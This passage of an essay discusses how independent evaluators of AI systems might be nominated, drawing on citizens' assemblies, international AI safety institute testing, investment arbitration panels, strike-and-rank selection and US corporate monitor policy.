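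The members of a citizens' assembly also lack the usual authority of representatives, because nobody elected them or can vote them out. Their claim rests on being a fair sample of the people affected, who might have reached similar conclusions if they had heard the same evidence. This is a reasonable basis for choosing among qualified evaluators once, but a weaker one for supervising the evaluator over the next three years, because the assembly will have disbanded by the time someone tries to cut the evaluator's access. Drawing a new group to decide on any renewal or removal would partly solve this.

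### A public without a membership roll

An AI developer's list of users would make a poor electoral roll. The hospital's patients have no account with the company that ranks them, and a person defrauded by a criminal using a chatbot has no account with the chatbot's developer. The list could also include one person several times, under different accounts. The company would control the list of people entitled to choose its reviewer and could decide which accounts were genuine. ICANN likewise kept exclusive control of its members' list, partly to protect their privacy.

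Verifying voters has become harder since 2000, when ICANN relied on few people bothering to invent them. AI agents can now fill in forms and answer emails cheaply, so someone who wanted a lenient evaluator could invent thousands of people to vote for one. Checking voters against an official population register would be much safer, but it would require a government's help, and no such register covers the whole world.

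Organisations are easier to verify, and they work well for some groups. The nurses' union can prove how many members it has, and an association of kidney patients can show that it existed before the hospital bought the software. If several associations claim to speak for the same patients, the ILO's experience suggests requiring them to try to agree, publishing the test of which ones are representative, and letting the losers appeal to someone other than the official who chose. Sixty people drawn by lot from the hospital's district could then choose among the associations' nominees. They would stand in for next year's patients, who cannot join an association yet.

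### Countries missing from the tests

Many people affected by AI have no representative even among the governments that test it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, November 2026) examined the three joint tests that an international network of AI safety institutes had published. The network has ten members, most from rich countries, and Kenya is the only African one. The testers evaluated models in Hindi and Telugu, but India has no institute in the network. A 2024 pilot reported results in Swahili and Yoruba with no documented African participation in the analysis.

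Membership alone gave Kenya limited control. Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority, which is the power to decide what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computers, data, funding and model access that the test needs. They recorded what each institute had designed and whether it had run any models.

In the February 2025 test, Kenyan staff checked the answers in Kiswahili (Swahili) and wrote the analysis of them. In July they contributed ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, which gave them some say over what the network tested. But Singapore's institute ran those tasks on its own platform, supplied the scoring guides and led the analysis. There is no record of Kenya running a model itself in either exercise.

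This mattered because the scoring was unreliable. In July the software that judged the models' behaviour disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which AI model did the judging. In most categories of risk the disagreement was greatest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Suppose a model writes most of a fraudulent message in Kiswahili and adds a warning, and the software records this as a refusal. A Kenyan reviewer could spot the mistake, but might have no way to change the scoring and run the test again.

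Adan and colleagues caution that the scoring software might have failed even if Kenya had been in charge, because such software tends to be worse in languages with less data. National income doesn't explain the division of work, since Canada also has no record of running models. Both countries may have chosen their roles, or the published reports may simply give more detail about the institutes that led the work.

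Adan and colleagues also looked at 12 AI evaluation projects that concerned Africa. The two most independent, one by Sunbird AI in Uganda and one by South African universities, controlled both their designs and their computers. Projects designed by Africans but run on credits from companies such as OpenAI were only partly independent, because the companies could stop providing the credits. This finding is partly true by definition, since the paper's definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. The 12 projects are also only those that published enough to study. Still, they give a realistic idea of how much a right to nominate would help people who control nothing else. For example, a Kenyan consumers' group could nominate an excellent evaluator who might then have to ask the developer for free credits to run the tests.

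More computers would not always solve the problem. In a Spanish-led study of AI for reading pregnancy scans, hospitals in five African countries supplied images from 120 patients. Ten people at African institutions became co-authors for collecting the images, but all the analysis took place in Spain, on a single ordinary graphics card that almost any university could afford. The African hospitals had no role in designing the study, and perhaps lacked the specialists to carry it out.

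Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test lead at least one part of it, including the scoring, and get direct access to the models. Participants should also be free to publish separately and keep using the tools they helped build. These changes would give Kenya's institute much more control, but it would still speak for Kenya's government. Every member of the network is a public body, and patients, workers or speakers of a neglected language may want to test something their government would rather not test.

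The tens of millions of Telugu speakers could have a say without waiting for India to join the network. The network could ask universities and consumer groups in the two Indian states where most of them live to jointly nominate an evaluator. It could then give that evaluator its own access to the models and the final say on how to score answers in Telugu. The nominating groups would not represent every speaker, but they would be more likely to notice a bad translation than an institute with no Telugu-speaking staff.

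## Arbitrators and corporate monitors nominated by opposing sides

A consumer group would probably distrust an evaluator the developer picked, and the developer would distrust the group's choice. Arbitration, in which private judges settle a dispute outside the courts, addresses this distrust by letting each side nominate a judge. By contrast, when American prosecutors place a monitor in a company that has settled a criminal case, the company proposes names and the government can reject them.

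### A panel of three

Suppose a mining company demands $200 million from a government for allegedly cancelling its licence illegally. Each side names one arbitrator. As Albert Jan van den Berg, a Dutch arbitrator, explains, the two sides may then choose the third together, or leave the choice to their nominees or an arbitration institution. The third arbitrator chairs the panel, and two votes out of three usually decide the case.

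The main arbitration rules require all three arbitrators to be impartial. If both nominees always voted for their own side, the chair would cast the deciding vote in every case, but a stubborn nominee could still influence the result. Suppose the chair thinks a company's licence was worth $80 million, and the government's nominee won't award anything. If the company's nominee offers to agree to $100 million, the chair may accept to get a majority.

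Daily Jus' *Exploring Dissenting Opinions in Arbitral Awards* (2026) covers 93 panel decisions. In almost all of them, each party had nominated an arbitrator and the two nominees had picked the chair. In 26 of the 93, the panel decided by majority.

### Dissents by the loser's nominee

Van den Berg published the best-known evidence on nominees' loyalty in 2011, in a survey of about 150 published decisions in disputes between investors and states. A party's nominee had written a separate opinion in 34 of them (22%), and in every case the losing side had nominated that arbitrator. In *Charles Brower’s problem with 100 per cent*, van den Berg (2015) worries that parties may now expect their nominee to dissent whenever they lose.

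If winners' and losers' nominees had been equally likely to dissent, the chance of all 34 dissents coming from losers' nominees would have been about one in 17 billion. But the pattern doesn't prove that being nominated biased anyone, because parties pick people who already share their views.

In a treaty dispute between a mining company and a government, the company's lawyers will read the candidates' writings and choose someone who has long argued that treaties protect investors broadly, while the government will choose someone who reads the same treaties narrowly. If the chair sides with the company, the government's nominee may honestly disagree, while the company's nominee has nothing to dissent from. Two sincere nominees would therefore produce the pattern that van den Berg found, in which dissents come from the losing side's nominee.

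Brower and Rosenberg, in *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*, attribute arbitrators' dissents in favour of the parties that appointed them to a "shared outlook". Van den Berg replies that this may explain some dissents but hardly all. His reply is weaker than it sounds, because if parties carefully choose arbitrators who share their outlook, the proportion of dissents favouring the appointing party should be closer to 100%.

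Later studies found a similar but less extreme pattern. Gáspár-Szilágyi and Létourneau-Tremblay, in *A question of impartiality*, examined 117 dissents and found that dissenting was significantly linked to nomination by the losing side, but not to the arbitrator's nationality or gender. Peinhardt and Miller (2026), in *Dissenting for career advancement*, looked at each arbitrator's first dissent in cases completed by 2022. In these dissents, investors' nominees favoured the investor 70% of the time, and states' nominees favoured the state 76% of the time. Peinhardt and Miller think the difference from van den Berg's 100% may be due to which cases they included or how they classified the dissents.

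They also found that 86% of cases had no dissent. In many of these, the losing side's nominee must have accepted the decision, or at least not objected in writing. This is evidence that nominees are not simply advocates, although some unanimous decisions were probably compromises that gave each side something.

Dissenting may still help an arbitrator win nominations. After a first dissent, an arbitrator's later work was more likely to be as a party's nominee, by 11 percentage points for investors and 28 for states, and 17 points less likely to be as a chair. These are correlations, and some dissenters were already well known for favouring one side. But the same incentive could easily arise in AI. If an evaluator wrote a minority report defending one developer, other developers might want to nominate her, while public-interest groups might no longer accept her as a chair.

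### Assigning the nomination by chance

To separate a nominee's existing views from the effect of being nominated, researchers have to randomize who nominates whom. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, did this in a survey of professional arbitrators around the world. Each arbitrator read about an invented dispute and decided how the two sides should share the costs of the arbitration. The researchers randomly told some that one of the parties had appointed them and others that the appointment was blind, meaning they did not know who had chosen them.

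Puig's early account of the experiment, Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, reports results from 266 participants. Participants appointed by one party were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay the costs. Because the groups were assigned at random, a shared outlook with the appointing party can't explain the gap. Being chosen by one side seems to make people favour it, even in an imaginary case.

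The experiment tested a single decision in which arbitrators have a lot of discretion, and they made it without hearing evidence or talking to colleagues. The effect might be smaller where the facts leave less discretion. An evaluator has little discretion when counting how many of 500 dangerous requests a safeguard blocked, but a lot when judging whether a 2% failure rate is acceptable. The effect could also be larger in real cases, because nobody in the experiment was hoping for another job from the party that appointed them.

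Puig suggests hiding from arbitrators which side nominated them. This might reduce the effect of being nominated, but each side could still choose people who agreed with it. A reader of his article pointed out that nominees would also probably guess who had chosen them once the arguments began. For example, a researcher who had spent ten years studying patients harmed by software would quickly realize that the developer hadn't nominated her.

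### Paulsson's case for ending party nominations

Jan Paulsson, a prominent arbitrator, called in a 2010 lecture for an end to each side nominating its own arbitrator. He wanted the parties to choose every arbitrator jointly, or a neutral body to do it, preferably from an existing list of qualified people. A year earlier, in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Are Unilateral Appointments Defensible?* (2009), he had argued that parties nominate arbitrators to help them win, and so bring their dispute into the panel's deliberations. Mourre (2010), in *Are unilateral appointments defensible?*, summarises Paulsson's further point that nobody can expect a party to accept the legitimacy of a decision by its opponent's arbitrator.

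Brower and Rosenberg answer that parties trust a panel they helped to create, so the loser is less likely to challenge the result. They think a clever party won't nominate a partisan, because the other arbitrators would stop listening to him. They also object that a neutral list moves the politics to whoever compiles it, since candidates would need good connections with governments or the institution to get on it. Their weakest argument traces the right to nominate back to a 1794 treaty between Britain and the United States, because the age of a practice doesn't show that it is good.

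Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, cites a 2017 survey in which 79% of respondents said that nominating an arbitrator gives a party more confidence in the process. Only 7% had a lot of confidence in institutions' ability to choose well. Party nomination was still standard in 2017, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Call to Remove Unilateral Appointments*. But the Netherlands abandoned it in a draft model investment treaty, according to Global Arbitration News' *The Netherlands Draft Model BIT Abandons Party-Appointed Arbitrators* (2018).

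Rogers notes that this defence is almost entirely about the parties' confidence. That may be enough when two companies are arguing over a contract, but not when the decision affects people who did not nominate anyone, as a review of a widely used AI model would.

She would keep party nominees but make them devil's advocates who challenge whatever the rest of the panel is inclined to believe. She argues that removing them would not remove bias, because all judges have some. For example, *The David Effect and ISDS* (Puig and Strezhnev, 2017), another paper from the same survey, found that arbitrators were more likely to reimburse a winning state's legal costs if the state was poor than if it was rich. A neutral appointing body would not change that.

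Rogers's proposal suits AI safety well. Evaluators come from a small field and have often worked together, so they may share assumptions that an outsider's nominee would question. But a devil's advocate is useful only if the chair is willing to be persuaded, so the choice of chair matters more than the choice of either nominee.

### A strike-and-rank example

Strike-and-rank lets two sides jointly choose a chair or a sole reviewer. Each side deletes names from a common list and ranks the rest. The arbitration rules of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission, include a version in which an outside authority sends both sides the same list of at least three names.

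Suppose the developer of the hospital's AI system and a patients' association have to agree on a reviewer. A neutral authority gives them seven names. Each side strikes two and ranks the other five, with 1 for its favourite. The candidate with the lowest combined ranking among those neither side struck becomes the reviewer.

| Candidate | Background | Developer | Association | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
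| Avila | Used to work for the developer | 1 | Struck | Out |
| Brandt | Tests software, mostly for AI companies | 2 | Struck | Out |
| Chen | University computer scientist | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Dube | Hospital safety inspector | 4 | 3 | **7** |
| Ekström | Government statistician | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Farah | Studies patients harmed by software | Struck | 2 | Out |
| Grant | Campaigns against automated triage | Struck | 1 | Out |

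Dube gets the job. She is nobody's first choice, but both sides can live with her.

The developer would have preferred Chen to Dube, and it can get him by lying about its ranking. It expects the association to strike Avila and Brandt, so it loses nothing by ranking them below Chen. If it ranks Chen first, Avila second and Brandt third, Chen's total falls to 6 and he beats Dube.

The association can use the same tactic. If it ranks Dube first and Ekström second, ahead of the two candidates it expects the developer to strike, Dube's total falls to 5 and she wins again. The developer can respond by moving Dube from fourth to last, behind Ekström. Chen, Dube and Ekström then tie at 6 points, and the authority can't use the rankings to decide whom to appoint.

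If both sides saw the strikes first and then ranked only the remaining candidates, neither could gain by ranking candidates who were certain to be struck. The developer could still force a tie by ranking Dube last, but if the authority settled ties by lot, the developer would risk getting Ekström, whom it likes least of the three.

Who writes the list matters much more than any of this. If the developer wrote it, it could include five consultants like Brandt who are friendly to the developer, and two plainly unacceptable candidates, such as its chief executive's brother and one of its own salesmen. The association would have to use both its strikes on those two and could then only rank the five consultants. Unlimited strikes would let it reject everyone, but the result would then depend on what happens when the list is empty. It would be fairer to let each side propose three names and the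 authority add a seventh. With two strikes each, neither side could remove all the other's candidates.

Even when both sides choose from a random list of arbitrators, the side that knows more about the people on it has an advantage. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2018) studied disputes between consumers and financial firms in which each side strikes names from such a list. It found that giving the parties more choice helps informed consumers but hurts uninformed ones. A financial firm that has been through dozens of cases knows which arbitrators are generous, while most of its customers have never been through one. A patients' association choosing its first evaluator would be at the same disadvantage as those customers.

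Publishing each evaluator's record would help the association, but it could also distort the reviews. *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?* (Klement and Neeman, 2013) shows in a model that arbitrators may deliberately decide wrongly when the right decision would make them look biased. An evaluator who had found serious faults in four models in a row might understate the faults in the fifth so that developers would stop striking her name. Publishing her full reports would be safer than publishing a tally, since readers could see whether the faults were real.

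### When one side refuses to take part

Any method of joint nomination needs a rule for deadlock, and the rule has to cover a side that won't nominate at all. The peace treaties that Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania signed in 1947 provided for panels of three to settle disputes. Each side would name one member, and if the two sides couldn't agree on the third, the UN Secretary-General would appoint one. When Western governments accused the three countries of violating human rights, the three refused to name their members. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that the Secretary-General couldn't appoint a third member until both sides had named theirs, so the panels never met.

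Modern arbitration rules let an outside authority step in when appointments stall. Under the UNCITRAL rules, if a party hasn't named its arbitrator within 30 days of hearing of the other side's choice, the other side may ask the authority to make the appointment. The authority can also name the chair if the two nominees can't agree on one within 30 days.

If a developer can keep selling its system until a reviewer starts work, it may reject every name to delay the review. If sales have to wait for the reviewer, a campaign group that wants the system banned has a reason to do the same. A short deadline, after which the authority chooses for any side that has missed it, stops either side from stalling for long. The authority must be independent of both sides, as the International Labour Organization's chair was on the Bangladesh Accord's joint committee.

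### How companies propose their own monitors

A corporate monitor is an outsider who checks whether a company is keeping the promises it made to settle a criminal case. The company pays the monitor. American prosecutors had more freedom to choose monitors until the Justice Department restricted it after a scandal.

In 2007 Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, settled with several makers of artificial hips and knees over payments to surgeons. To monitor one of them, Zimmer, he chose a firm run by John Ashcroft, a former attorney general who had been his boss. The firm stood to receive between $28 million and $52 million from Zimmer. The appointment looked like a favour, whether or not Ashcroft would do the job well, and a company that fears prosecution is in no position to dispute the fee. Congress held hearings, and in March 2008 the Justice Department barred its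 chief prosecutors from choosing or vetoing monitors on their own. It required a committee to consider candidates and the deputy attorney general to approve the choice.

In cases handled by the department's Criminal Division, the company now normally proposes three candidates for monitor and says which one it prefers. Prosecutors interview them, a committee reviews the choice and senior officials approve it. If the department finds none of them suitable, the company has to propose others.

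*Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) revised the US Department of Justice's corporate monitor policy in May 2025. According to *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (Morgan Lewis, 2025), the memo kept the core of the earlier policies but added limits on costs and budgets. It also requires regular meetings between the company, the monitor and the prosecutors.

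After Zimmer, companies understandably wanted a limit on costs, but a budget also limits what a monitor can find. If it covers visits to three foreign offices and the bribes came from a fourth, even a fully independent monitor may miss them. The meetings could settle disputes over access early, but they also give the company a regular chance to argue that the monitor is doing too much.

The department's veto is much stronger than a single strike, because it can keep rejecting names and can prosecute a company that doesn't cooperate. But the company still writes the list, so it can propose three respected former prosecutors who now defend companies, and the department will have trouble objecting to people so much like its own staff. Department officials also move into this work. According to Compliance Week, Charles Duross oversaw 17 monitorships in four years as head of the department's foreign-bribery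 unit, then joined a law firm that advises companies.

Unlike some other parts of the department, the Antitrust Division still selects monitors in some criminal cases or recommends them to a court, under a policy set out in *Selection of Monitors in Antitrust Division Criminal Cases* (Assefi, 2025).

The Criminal Division's procedure also matters only when prosecutors want a monitor. The division's Fraud Section imposed five monitorships in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024 and one in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Building Trust from Day One*. The drop came before the 2025 memo, so the memo didn't cause it.

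The people a company harmed have no right to nominate its monitor. Boeing agreed in 2024 to plead guilty to fraud over its 737 MAX, two of which had crashed, killing 346 people. Under the deal, the Justice Department would choose a monitor with Boeing's input. Victims' families objected that the deal was too weak, and a federal judge rejected it, partly because it gave the court too small a role in choosing the monitor. In 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute, and Boeing had to hire a compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor. The families had helped defeat the first deal but had no power to require a stronger one.

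Affected people may not learn what a monitor finds, either. In 2017 a federal appeals court kept a monitor's report on the bank HSBC secret after one of the bank's customers had asked to see it.

### Joint nomination for AI reviews

The opposing sides in arbitration are easy to identify because one has brought a claim against the other. In a criminal settlement, the prosecutor opposes the company. An AI review often has a developer on one side and no clear opponent on the other. The patients' association could fill that role for the hospital's system if it had money to research the candidates. For a danger that threatens everyone, a government might have to represent the public. That works only while the government is willing to oppose the developer, and the rise and fall in monitorships suggests that this willingness may not last.

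An authority to break deadlocks would be easier to arrange. A law could give the job to a court or an existing arbitration institution, though either would need technical advice to draw up a sensible list of candidates.

The shortage of evaluators is a harder problem, as it is for random assignment. If each side can strike two names, the list needs at least five to guarantee that one remains. Suppose only three groups are qualified to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. With one strike each, the two sides could leave a single group, which would get the job whether or not either side liked it. With only two qualified groups, they could leave none. When the field is this small, it would be better to replace strikes that need no reason with documented objections, as Kalkar and colleagues propose.

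A panel of three needn't make the shortage worse, because one technical team could do the testing while the panel decided what the results meant. The developer might nominate an engineer and the patients' association a doctor, and the two organizations would agree on a chair. All three members would need the same access to the results and the right to order further tests. Otherwise, the engineer could rely on information from the developer that the doctor had never seen.

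Such a panel should publish its dissents. Van den Berg wants party nominees in investment cases to stop writing them for now, partly because they weaken the authority of the decision. That concern is reasonable when the purpose is to end a dispute, but a safety review is supposed to inform later decisions. If the panel split over whether a 2% failure rate was acceptable, a hospital could read both opinions before buying the system.
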